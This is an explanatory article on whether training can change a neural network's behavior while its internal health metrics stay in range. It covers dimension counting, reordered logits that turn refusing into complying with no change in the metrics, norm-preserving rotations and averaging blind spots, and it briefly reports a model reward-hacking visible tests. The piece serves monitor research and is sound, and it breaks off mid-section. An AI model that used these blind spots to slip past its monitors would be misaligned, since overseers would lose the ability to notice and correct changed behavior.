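# Can optimization keep a neural network's internal health metrics normal while its behavior changes?

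## What internal health metrics measure and how training can act on them

An internal health metric is one or a few numbers that engineers compute from a neural network's internal state and compare with a normal range. A reading outside the range raises an alarm. These metrics require little extra computation because the network already produces the underlying quantities, and nobody has to read or grade its answers. They are also coarse, because they summarize many thousands of numbers in a few. Training changes the internal state and therefore what the model does. The question is whether optimization, meaning any process that changes a model to improve a score, can change the model's behavior while keeping the metrics in their normal range.

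Suppose a company runs a language model for customer service and tracks on a dashboard its mean activation norm, token entropy and energy score, each averaged over the past hour. The engineers set a normal range for each metric using data from a week when the model worked well. The company then trains the model further on new data, and all three metrics stay within their ranges. The engineers would like to conclude that the model still behaves as it did before.

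That dashboard is invented, but Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) published something close to it in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*. Their "Fatigue Index" combines three signals at every step of text generation: how much attention the model still gives the prompt (weight 0.40), how far entropy strays from a "healthy band" (0.35), and how far the internal state has drifted from where it was at the end of the prompt (0.25). They chose the settings in a small preliminary pass and then kept them fixed. They also warn that developers could optimize a system for the index without making the system more reliable.

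### Activations, logits and probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that update them. The vector a layer outputs for a token is called an activation. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) studies Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers and vectors of 1,024 entries. Counting one vector per layer, the model produces 28,672 numbers for each token.

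From the last activation the model computes one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The last step in an image classifier is the same, with one logit for each class.

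### The general metrics

The activation norm is the length of an activation vector h with n entries:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

The activation norm measures an activation's size but not its direction. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) logged it at each step of generation. The drift signal in the Fatigue Index is the norm of the difference between the current activation and the activation at the last token of the prompt.

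Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. In the three-token example it is about 0.83, using natural logarithms. The normal range depends heavily on the model and the setting. Adeseye and colleagues ran four small models on a set of factual questions and found mean entropies between 0.12 and 0.68. All four would fall far below the range of 3.8 to 5.0 that Marwah and colleagues treat as healthy. Averages also hide variation between tokens. In the model with the mean of 0.68, the entropy of single tokens ranged from zero to 5.66.

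The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, who wanted a sign that a classifier had met an input unlike its training data. It is

E = −T · log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1. Ordinary training pushes energy down on data like the training set, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Energy registers something that entropy cannot. Add 5 to each logit in the example, giving 7, 6 and 5, and the probabilities do not move at all, nor does the entropy, but the energy falls from −2.41 to −7.41. Liu and colleagues illustrate the point with two images, one familiar and one not, to which a classifier gave top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

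For language models, *D²HScore* (2025) describes a version that averages the energy over all tokens of a response. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) takes the logits from a frozen reference model instead of the model in training. Training then cannot change the energy of a fixed piece of text, so the average can change only if the model writes different responses.

Norm, entropy and energy each need only one token. Other metrics describe the shape of a whole set of activations, which engineers collect by running the model on a fixed batch of text. One is the log-volume. *Semantic Volume* (2025) defines it, for vectors that represent whole texts, as

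log det(VᵀV + εI)

where the columns of V are the vectors, scaled to length one, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. The square root of det(VᵀV) is the volume of the box with slanted sides that the vectors span. Two vectors at right angles span an area of 1, and at 30 degrees an area of 0.5. If they coincide the area is zero and its logarithm runs off to minus infinity, which is why the formula needs ε. Wang uses a related quantity, which compares the log-determinant of the activations' covariance matrix with the value it would have if the same total variance lay evenly in all directions.

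Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations really use. The eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix give the variance along each principal direction. Dividing each by their sum gives shares qᵢ, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

If the variance lies evenly along ten directions, the effective rank is exactly 10. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tracks this number, divided by the vector length, partly because it takes little enough compute for routine use. A popular variant, RankMe, uses the singular values of the raw activation matrix instead of the eigenvalues, which can change the result substantially. In a middle layer of the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found an effective rank of 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, because a single direction held 99.5% of the variance. RankMe on the same activations was 120, so a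 metric labeled "rank" means little without its formula.

KL divergence needs a second model for comparison, usually a copy from before the latest training. If p is the current model's next-token distribution and q the reference model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. With p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.37, and swapping them gives about 0.51. It is the only one of these metrics that compares outputs directly, but teams usually plot a single average over whatever text they sampled.

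### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

A metric needs a threshold before it can serve as an alarm. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to flag an input when its score reaches the threshold. People normally choose the threshold from healthy data alone, because failures are rare and no one knows what form future ones will take. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) start from a false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy responses that may set off the monitor. With 1,000 healthy responses and a 5% budget, they would choose the lowest threshold at which at most 50 of those responses raise an alarm, and keep it for all later tests.

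Monitoring more metrics requires a lower false-alarm rate for each test. Wang monitors five metrics and treats both a rise and a fall in each as suspicious, which makes ten tests. To guarantee a total false-alarm rate of at most 5% without assuming anything about how the tests are related, each test can have a rate of at most 0.5%.

Researchers often use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case (a failure, say) higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.6 and three healthy cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUROC measures how well a detector ranks one set of cases but does not supply a threshold, so *From Probe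 Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats good offline prediction and a calibrated alarm as claims that need separate evidence.

### Probes

A probe also turns an activation into one number, but it looks for something in particular. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some concept, such as harmful content, and fit a small classifier to tell them apart. The commonest form is linear. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write it as

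q(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b

where z now stands for the activation, v is a direction, b is a constant, and the angle brackets mean "multiply the entries pairwise and add up". Rotate an activation without changing its length and the norm stays the same, while the probe's score will generally change. A general metric has no opinion about which direction matters. A probe depends on one, and the direction that carried a concept when the researchers fitted the probe may no longer carry it after further training. For this reason studies distinguish the original probe, reused on the changed model, from a refitted probe, which they train afresh on the changed model's activations.

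### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. For a language model, the usual loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The training program computes the gradient, which lists how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Wang fine-tunes all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B this way, mostly on a public collection of instructions and answers, and measures the metrics at regular intervals on the same 256 held-out sequences. Because these sequences stay the same, any change in the metrics comes from the model.

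In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself rather than on example answers. A program or another model gives each answer a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, train an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the training method, GRPO, reinforces those that score above the rest of their group. The reward depends mainly on a test shown in the prompt. This allows reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not want, here mostly by hard-coding the answer to the visible test.

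### Four ways optimization can meet a metric

In the mildest case, engineers only monitor the metric. Neither the loss nor the reward includes it, so it changes or stays the same only as a side effect of training for something else. Wang's fine-tuning runs and the company's dashboard both work this way.

Other training methods deliberately hold a metric at a target. The metric is usually entropy, because a model whose entropy collapses stops trying new answers. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives the model a bonus for entropy and adjusts its size automatically. The bonus grows when entropy falls below a lower bound, shrinks when entropy rises above an upper bound, and otherwise stays the same. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) bases the target on the model's entropy at the first training step and applies the bonus only to questions that are hard for the model.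 A penalty on KL divergence similarly pulls the model back toward its reference copy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) drops this penalty on the ground that it often has little effect or is a hindrance in reasoning tasks. When training uses a bonus or penalty of this kind, a steady reading is partly a result of that control.

The metric can also be part of the reward. If R is the task reward, s the monitor's score and α a coefficient, the model trains on R − α·s. An answer scored as more suspicious gets a lower reward, and the update makes similar answers rarer. The update uses only the value of s and has no information about which model weights produced it, so this method works by changing what the model tends to write.

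Finally, the gradient of the metric can flow into the weights. Training then computes how each weight affects the score and adjusts the weights to lower it directly, so the score of the same text can fall. Fel and colleagues give an equation with one term for the change in which outputs the model samples and another for the change in the score of a fixed output. "Detaching" the score, so that no gradient flows through it, removes the second term. But if the probe reads the model in training, the activations it reads still shift with every update. Only reading from a frozen copy prevents that.

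Training set-ups can combine these routes. Zhou and Tao include their probe's score in the reward and also let its gradient reach the weights. An entropy bonus that holds entropy at a target also commonly acts through a gradient. Liu and colleagues use the energy score both to measure an already trained classifier and as a training loss that pushes familiar images below one energy level and unfamiliar images above another.

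### What counts as a change in behavior

A change in behavior here means a measured difference in outputs, so a shift in activations that leaves every output the same does not count. The simplest measurements detect a difference without judging whether the outputs are better or worse. For example, *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) counts how often the model's most likely next token is the same as before training. Other measurements grade the outputs. Zhou and Tao run each program on held-out tests as well as the visible one, and count separately the programs that pass every test and those that pass the visible test but fail at least one held-out test. The held-out tests do not affect the reward, so they provide an independent behavioral check, meaning a test of the model's behavior that played no part in its training. Wang uses the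 prediction loss on held-out text and calls it a proxy. A rise in that loss means that the model predicts the text less well, which is a real change in its outputs but does not show how well it would now perform a task.

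## How much a few numbers leave undetermined

If all the metrics on a dashboard stay flat, the model's internal state must have satisfied a few equations. Geometry gives a first estimate of how much that state can still vary. The estimate here uses the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion weights. It has 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 entries (Sarkar and Deka, 2026, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*).

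### Counting the free dimensions

An activation with three entries is a point in three-dimensional space. If its norm must be 5, the point can lie anywhere on a sphere of radius 5, which is a two-dimensional surface. Fixing the value of a second metric usually confines the point to a curve on that sphere, and fixing a third usually leaves only isolated points. The set of all states with the same metric values is called a level set.

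In general, fixing k smooth metrics on a state with d entries leaves a level set of dimension d − k, provided no metric's gradient is a linear combination of the others' gradients. For example, if d = 4,096, fixing the norm, entropy and energy for the last activation leaves 4,093 dimensions. Fixing seven more metrics would leave 4,086.

The rule can fail where a metric reaches an extreme value, because the metric's gradient vanishes there. For example, the largest possible entropy fixes every probability, as does a KL divergence of exactly zero. An entropy of zero is less informative, because any one token could have all the probability.

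Training changes weights rather than activations, but the same count applies. Suppose a team records 10 metrics in each of 32 layers on each of 10,000 prompts and requires every reading to stay exactly the same. This gives 3.2 million equations, which in a model with 8 billion weights remove at most 0.04% of the dimensions and leave about 7.997 billion. If the team keeps only each metric's average over the prompts in each layer, it has 320 equations.

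### The same scores in a different order

A free dimension matters only if moving along it changes what the model does. Consider a model that has to choose between three next steps, and suppose that training reverses the order of its logits:

| Next step | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 3 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.04 |
| ask | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
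| comply | 0 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.84 |

The model has gone from almost always refusing to almost always complying, but all three metrics are unchanged. The entropy is still 0.524 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the energy is still −3.17, and the norm of the logit vector is still √(9 + 1 + 0) = 3.16. They stay the same because each formula adds up one term per token, and the order of addition makes no difference.

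With three metrics and three logits, the count gives a level set of dimension zero, that is, a set of isolated points. There are at least six of these points, one for each ordering of the three logits, so the metrics don't determine the logits uniquely.

With a full vocabulary, too, entropy, energy, logit norm, the highest probability and the gap between the top two depend only on the list of scores, not on which token has which score. An engineer could therefore change a real model's behavior without changing these metrics by swapping the two rows of the last weight matrix that produce the logits for "refuse" and "comply". If the model does not also use those rows to read its input, every activation leading up to the choice stays the same. KL divergence from the original model would detect the swap, because it compares the two distributions token by token.

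### Rotated activations

Metrics of size and shape can miss rotations. For example, the activation (3, 4) has norm 5, and a later layer that reads only the first entry gets 3. Rotating the activation by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). Its norm is still 5, but the layer now gets −4.

Log-volume and effective rank do not change either if the same rotation applies to every activation in the batch. A rotation is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, so rotating the vectors in V gives

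(QV)ᵀ(QV) = VᵀQᵀQV = VᵀV

and the log-volume depends only on VᵀV. For the covariance matrix, a rotation turns the principal directions but leaves the variance along each of them alone. Effective rank uses only those variances.

Each pair of axes defines a plane in which to rotate, so rotations in d dimensions form a space of dimension d(d − 1)/2. That is 3 in three-dimensional space and 8,386,560 when d = 4,096.

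In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) use this blind spot to keep a user's text private. The user's computer rotates the activations with a secret matrix and sends them to an outside server, which runs most of the model on them. The server can still compute the activations' norms and the distances between them. Without the rotation, a simple attack on the activations placed the right token among its ten best guesses more than 35% of the time. With the rotation, none of the attacks they tried did so more than 1.3% of the time. They do not claim that recovery is impossible in principle, and repeated tokens remain visible, but norms and distances were of little practical help in recovering the text.

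### Length and direction

For the last activation, even the constraint that a norm does impose is nearly irrelevant to the output. Many language models normalize this activation before they compute logits. Yukhimchuk and colleagues write a common form of the operation, RMS normalization, as

RMSNorm(x) = γ√d · x / √(‖x‖² + ε)

where γ is a learned number and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose ‖x‖ is 100 and ε is 0.04. The vector x / √(‖x‖² + ε) then has length 0.999998. Doubling every entry of x doubles the norm to 200 and raises that length to 0.9999995, so the logits change by about 1.5 parts in a million. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes the operation as mapping the activation to a sphere of fixed radius. On the three-metric dashboard, then, a norm from the last layer would fix a coordinate on which the output hardly depends.

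Norms in earlier layers do matter, because each block of layers in these models reads a normalized copy of the activation but adds its result to the original. If an activation is doubled halfway through the network, everything that later blocks add is half as large relative to it.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the length (norm) and direction of activations separately in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on three versions of each activation: the original, the activation scaled to length one, and its length alone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the sentiment probe was 92.5% accurate on the original activation, 92.4% with the length removed, and 53.4% with only the length. Across all models and datasets, removing the length changed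 accuracy by at most 0.9 points, while probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, which is close to guessing.

They also rotated activations toward a concept while the model was writing, without changing any activation's norm. They set the rotation's strength by the cosine between the rotated activation and the concept's direction. At a cosine of 0.3, the targeted behaviors shifted by 6.0 percentage points on average, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by a factor of 1.7. At 0.7, perplexity was 152 times its normal value. Letting the norm grow by 20% reduced that to 84 times, while the targeted behavior changed by only 1.4 points. An unusual norm in a middle layer may therefore accompany broken text, but a normal norm is weak evidence about the text's tone or truthfulness. The tests covered four datasets and a single layer in each model,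 and other behaviors could affect the norm more.

### Free directions that change nothing

The dimension count also has a weakness in the other direction. Many changes that keep the metrics fixed may keep the outputs fixed too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, define the behavioral null space of a computation ψ on a set of states X as all vectors v for which

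ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Adding a vector v to the input x of a weight matrix W leaves the output unchanged whenever Wv = 0, because W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx. For example, if the rest of a network uses only the first two entries of a three-entry activation, the third can take any value without affecting the network's output.

The 4,093 free dimensions therefore don't each correspond to a different kind of behavior, and it is hard to measure how many of them affect the output. A small change v to the activation shifts the logits by approximately Jv, where the Jacobian J is a matrix of how much each logit responds to each entry of the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) that the null directions, where Jv = 0, then form a space of dimension d − rank(J), where d is the number of entries in the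 activation.

They put the effective rank for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at only about 60, which would make nearly every direction null, meaning that moving activations along it barely affects the output. But they computed the rank from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, which measures where activations vary, not which variations reach the output. Two hundred prompts also can't reveal more than 199 directions of variation. Their comparison of logits suggests a much higher rank. Adding a formality vector to Llama's activations moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding a random vector at right angles to it moved them by another 64. A randomly chosen direction would be unlikely to have such an effect if nearly all directions were null.

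Sarkar and Deka instead start from effects on the output. They estimate that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model, influence what the model produces. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130, whose upper end is well above the layer's total. A second measure that emphasizes the strongest effects gives about 280. Both numbers are indirect because they come from scoring features that a separate network finds in the activations. The argument holds for either value, since three metrics could fix at most three directions even if only 280 mattered.

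Some directions also have more influence than others. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged a Jacobian over 1,000 prompts for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that a small share of the directions accounts for most of the effect on the final activation. They call the strongest 1,536 directions "live" and the other 768 "quiet", and warn that the quiet ones are not an exact null space. Averaging can make a direction look quiet when it raises a score in one context and lowers it in another, because the two effects cancel.

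A small network from Grant and colleagues illustrates that whether a direction is harmless can depend on the context. The network computes scores for classes A, B and C from an activation and a context value c, then picks the class with the highest score, with ties going to A. An ordinary activation gives the scores 0.25, 0.25 and c − 1. After an intervention on the activation, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and c − 0.5. When c is 0.5, the network picks A either way, so the intervention appears to do nothing. When c is 1, the network still picks A with the ordinary activation but picks C with the altered one. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change, and ruling it out would require testing every context.

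A rotation can also be harmless, leaving the output exactly the same, if the weights that read the activation are rotated with it. In the two-entry example, the later layer read the first entry, which amounts to multiplying the activation by the weights (1, 0). The same quarter turn changes those weights to (0, 1), so the rotated activation (−4, 3) still yields 3. *ARO* (2026) explains that in a transformer, the usual design for language models, the same rotation has to apply to every matrix that reads from or writes to the main stream of activations, from the embeddings through all the layers to the output.

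According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), the rotation does not affect the nonlinear functions, because the adjusted input weights cancel it before each one and the adjusted output weights restore it afterward. RMS normalization divides by the norm, which rotation does not change, and any separate gain for each entry can be moved into the next weight matrix. *QuaRot* (2024) already uses this property to rotate language models so that they run well with four-bit numbers.

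All 8,386,560 dimensions of rotation are therefore redundant in weight space. That is more than the 3.2 million equations in the example above, though only about 0.1% of the model's weights. Norm, log-volume and effective rank stay the same whether or not the later weights follow the rotation, so they cannot distinguish a scrambled model from an unchanged one. A reused probe's score, by contrast, generally changes after a matched rotation, even though the behavior does not.

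### Whether training gets there

A level set contains the models that would pass a check. Its existence does not show that training would ever arrive at a different one. When an update changes the weights θ by a small step Δθ, a metric m changes by roughly

Δm ≈ ∇m · Δθ

so the metric holds still only if the step is nearly perpendicular to its gradient. In 8 billion dimensions almost any randomly chosen step is, since the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically around 1/√n, here about 0.00001. But training steps are not random. Fine-tuning on short, predictable answers, for instance, pushes entropy down directly. Training may also follow a far narrower path than the count allows, and in the simple networks that Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, review, a few well-chosen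 numbers do predict performance.

The refusal example also shows that training cannot hold the entropy at its starting value of 0.524 nats if it turns "refuse" into "comply" by many tiny steps, however large the vocabulary. At some point the most likely token has to change, and at that moment two tokens tie for first place. Neither can then have a probability above one half, so the entropy is at least log 2, or 0.693 nats. Halfway along the straight line from (3, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 3), it is 1.07 nats.

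Measuring the entropy on this one prompt after every update would therefore reveal the transition, even though the entropy is the same before and after it. An average over thousands of prompts might not show it, because different prompts can pass through their ties at different times while others become more certain.

### Tolerance bands and averages

So far the readings have had to match exactly, but real alarms allow a range. Requiring an exact value removes one dimension from the space of possible states, while allowing a range removes none, because a state strictly inside the range can move a little in every direction without setting off the alarm.

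The ranges also have to be wide enough for ordinary variation. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the norms of generated tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have a standard deviation equal to 12.5% of their mean. If the mean is 100, a band of two standard deviations on either side runs from 75 to 125. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the standard deviation is 21.1% of the mean, and the band runs from 58 to 142. Pooling all the tokens in a prompt makes the variation much larger, partly because the first token in some models has an unusually large norm. For the Llama model, the standard deviation is then 140% of the mean, which puts the lower end of the band at −180. Norms can't be negative, so a fall in the norm could never trigger an alarm.

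Averaging makes rare changes hard to detect. If 1,000 responses have an average norm of 100 and one response's norm doubles from 100 to 200, the mean rises to 100.1. If individual norms have a standard deviation of 12.5, the mean of 1,000 responses varies by about 0.4 between samples by chance, so a rise of 0.1 is too small to distinguish from that variation. An alarm set 5% above the normal mean would go off only once 50 of the 1,000 norms had doubled. Checking each response separately would catch the first one, since 200 is eight standard deviations above the mean. Opposite changes can also cancel. If ten norms rise by 30 and ten others fall by 30, the mean stays the same.

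In real models, two steering methods that Aparin and Gaintseva compared had different effects despite matching on average. One adds the same vector to every activation and then restores the activation's original norm. The other rotates every activation through the same angle, which also preserves its norm. Aparin and Gaintseva tuned both methods to produce the same mean concept score, which measures how strongly the activations point toward the concept. At high strength, rotation still raised perplexity much more. The scores of individual tokens were also spread differently around the shared mean.

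### When two models give the same readings

A more sophisticated detector does not help if it receives the same readings. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, prove this for detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Their proof takes a few lines and carries over to any monitor. Let R(M) be everything the monitor observes about a model M, and let g be the rule that turns these observations into a score. If R(M₁) = R(M₂) for two models, then

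g(R(M₁)) = g(R(M₂))

and the monitor either raises an alarm for both or for neither. It makes no difference whether g is a simple threshold or a large neural network, and collecting more observations of the same kind does not help either.

Behavioral tests have the same limit. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the values a model acts on as an unknown that evaluators try to infer from a finite set of tests. If two candidate sets of values lead to the same distribution of test results, the results can rule out other candidates but cannot distinguish between these two. An independent behavioral check would catch the reordered logits at once, but it would not establish what the model does on inputs unlike those in the test.

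Readings from two models rarely match exactly, so a detector's advantage depends on how much their distributions overlap. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. An alarm from the monitor is such an event, so the alarm rate on the changed model can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most that distance. If the distance is 0.03 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, no rule based on those readings can flag more than 8% of the cases from the changed model.

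The result depends entirely on what R includes. Entropy, energy and logit norm cannot distinguish the reordered model from the original, but a count of how often each one complies would.

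## What a single training curve can reveal

The dimension count treats a metric as a single reading, but a log with a value for every training step contains much more information. In the refusal example, it would show the entropy rising and then returning to its old value. In some networks, a few numbers predict performance throughout training, even though they leave nearly all the weights undetermined.

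### Two numbers that predict a network's error

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call such numbers summary statistics of learning, and physicists call them order parameters. The statistics must be few compared with the number of neurons, and they must be sufficient to predict behavior throughout learning. They are sufficient only if they follow a closed set of equations, in which their current values determine both the network's performance and how they will change next.

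The simplest example in their review is a perceptron, a network with one neuron. It combines an input x of D entries with a weight vector w and applies a function σ:

f(x) = σ(w·x / √D)

A second perceptron with fixed weights w*, the "teacher", supplies the correct answers. The "student" sees random inputs and adjusts w after each one. Its performance on new inputs then depends on two numbers:

Q = w·w / D  and  R = w·w* / D

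Q is the squared norm of the student's weights divided by D, and R is their overlap with the teacher's weights. When D is large and the learning rate suits it, training follows

d(Q, R)/dτ = F(Q, R)

where τ is the number of examples seen so far divided by D. The function F depends on the learning rate, the loss and σ. Given F and the starting values of Q and R, one can calculate the whole learning curve without following any individual weight.

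Suppose σ keeps only the sign, so the network sorts inputs into two classes. The student's error rate is then the angle between w and w* divided by 180 degrees. If both vectors have length √D, R is the cosine of that angle. At R = 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the error rate is 33%. At R = 0.9, the angle is 26 degrees and the error rate is 14%. With D = 1,000, fixing Q and R leaves w free to vary in 998 dimensions, and every student in that level set has the same error rate.

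These students can still behave very differently on particular inputs. For example, two of them can each be at 60 degrees to the teacher but on opposite sides. Each is wrong on a third of all inputs, but never on the same input as the other, so they disagree on two thirds of inputs. Q and R predict how often a student errs but not on which inputs. R also requires the teacher's weights, which nobody has for a real task, so an ordinary training log could include only Q.

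With more neurons, the statistics become tables of overlaps. For a student with N hidden neurons and a teacher with K, N + N² + NK numbers replace N + DN weights. If D is 1,000 and N and K are both 4, that is 36 numbers instead of 4,004. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) derives such equations for networks with two outputs, and *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses them to study training choices such as the learning-rate schedule.

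In very wide networks with many layers, the statistics are two matrices per layer, one comparing the activations for every pair of inputs and the other comparing the gradients. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues stress that the activation matrices alone are not generally sufficient to predict performance during learning. Effective rank and log-volume each reduce an activation matrix to one number and leave out the gradients, so they fall well short of the second requirement even in this theory.

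According to the review, summary statistics are enough to determine a network's performance but not all of its other properties. The activation matrices do not change under rotation, so the responses of individual neurons can reorganize completely without affecting them. The matrices can also miss details of the starting weights, since networks with normally distributed starting weights produced almost the same matrices as networks with starting weights of +1 or −1. This insensitivity is useful to neuroscientists, who can record only some of an animal's neurons and can't always find the same ones the next day. But the right statistics depend on the task, the architecture and the learning rule.

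### When two numbers stop being enough

*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) shows that a description can be sufficient for one part of training and fail in the next. The researchers study two-layer student and teacher networks whose width grows in proportion to the input size. When the student and teacher have 200 hidden neurons each, there are 40,000 overlaps between them, so the researchers track only the sum of the overlaps and the sum of their squares.

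Early in training, the overlaps follow a bell curve and these two order parameters predict the loss accurately. During this phase the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. Matching the quadratic part requires

WᵀW = W*ᵀW*

where W and W* are the two weight matrices. Any rotated version of the teacher, W = OW*, satisfies this equation, so each student neuron can still be a mixture of many teacher neurons.

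Later, individual student neurons line up with individual teacher neurons, and the loss falls again. Zhou and colleagues call this specialization. In their simulations with ReLU, a common activation function, the two order parameters that had predicted the loss had already settled at their final values by then, so they stayed flat while the network changed and improved. Training kept them there because moving them away from the values that match the teacher would have raised the loss. Zhou and colleagues can estimate when specialization begins but have found no small set of equations that describes it. Their results assume random inputs, a new example at every step and fixed output weights.

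### Comparing a loss curve with a smaller model's

Large language models have no known teacher, but engineers can compare one training run with another. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall on a single curve after simple rescaling, when each model is trained with the optimal amount of compute for its size.

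In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this regularity to monitor a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. They divided each loss curve by its final value, or by an estimate of that value for unfinished runs, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves matched when the models had the same learning-rate schedule, the same amount of data per weight and the same averaging time in the optimizer.

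In the first run of Bergsma and colleagues' 1.8-billion-weight model, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. But its curve had begun to diverge from that of a 500-million-weight model at about 60%, when the job restarted on different hardware resources. The cause was a numerical fault in the code that computes the loss. The fault appeared only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed it and resumed from an earlier point, the run followed the reference curve closely. *Abra* (2026) reports the same regularity in image-generating models and also proposes it as a check during training.

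A departure from the reference curve does not always mean a fault. When trained with the most data per weight, the larger models departed from the curve late in training because their loss on the training data improved more than expected, while their loss on held-out data remained as expected.

A flat loss curve, in turn, can hide a lot of change. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how the loss on each token changed between one training step and a step twice as late. They write the change in the average loss as

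|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

where M is the average size of the change per token and D is the share of those changes that cancel out. When progress slowed early in training, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in the average loss therefore shrank by a factor of 15, from 0.375 to 0.025, although the typical token's loss still changed two thirds as much as before. The model was getting better at some predictions and worse at others in almost equal measure.

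### Turning one log into a dimension estimate

*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation...* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026) tests how much one can learn from a single logged number without a reference run, using the pattern of its fluctuations instead of its level.

First they cut the log into overlapping windows, 1,000 steps long in the image-classifier experiments. In each window they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so multiplying the whole log by 10 makes no difference. Then they form delay vectors. If z is the standardized log, each vector consists of E values taken τ steps apart:

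yₜ = (zₜ, zₜ₊τ, …, zₜ₊₍E₋₁₎τ)

For the image classifiers, E is 20 and τ is 1, so the first vector contains steps 1 to 20 and the second contains steps 2 to 21. The window yields 981 vectors.

For example, if the log repeats the values 0, 1, 0, −1 and each vector has two consecutive entries, the vectors are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), which are four points on a circle, and then they repeat. The vectors from a smooth wave, sampled often enough, trace out a whole closed curve, which is one-dimensional. If the log has several independent rhythms, the vectors spread over a surface or a higher-dimensional shape.

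To estimate that dimension, they measure the distances from each vector to its 20 nearest neighbors. They ignore vectors that begin within 19 steps of it, because those share some of the same values. On a curve, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbors, and on a surface it quadruples the number. Comparing the distances gives the estimate:

d = (n(k − 1) − 1) / Σᵢ Σⱼ log(rᵢₖ / rᵢⱼ)

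Here n is the number of vectors, k is 20, rᵢⱼ is the distance from vector i to its jth nearest neighbor, and j runs from 1 to k − 1. Apart from a small correction, d is 1 divided by the average log ratio. If the average is 0.25, d is about 4.

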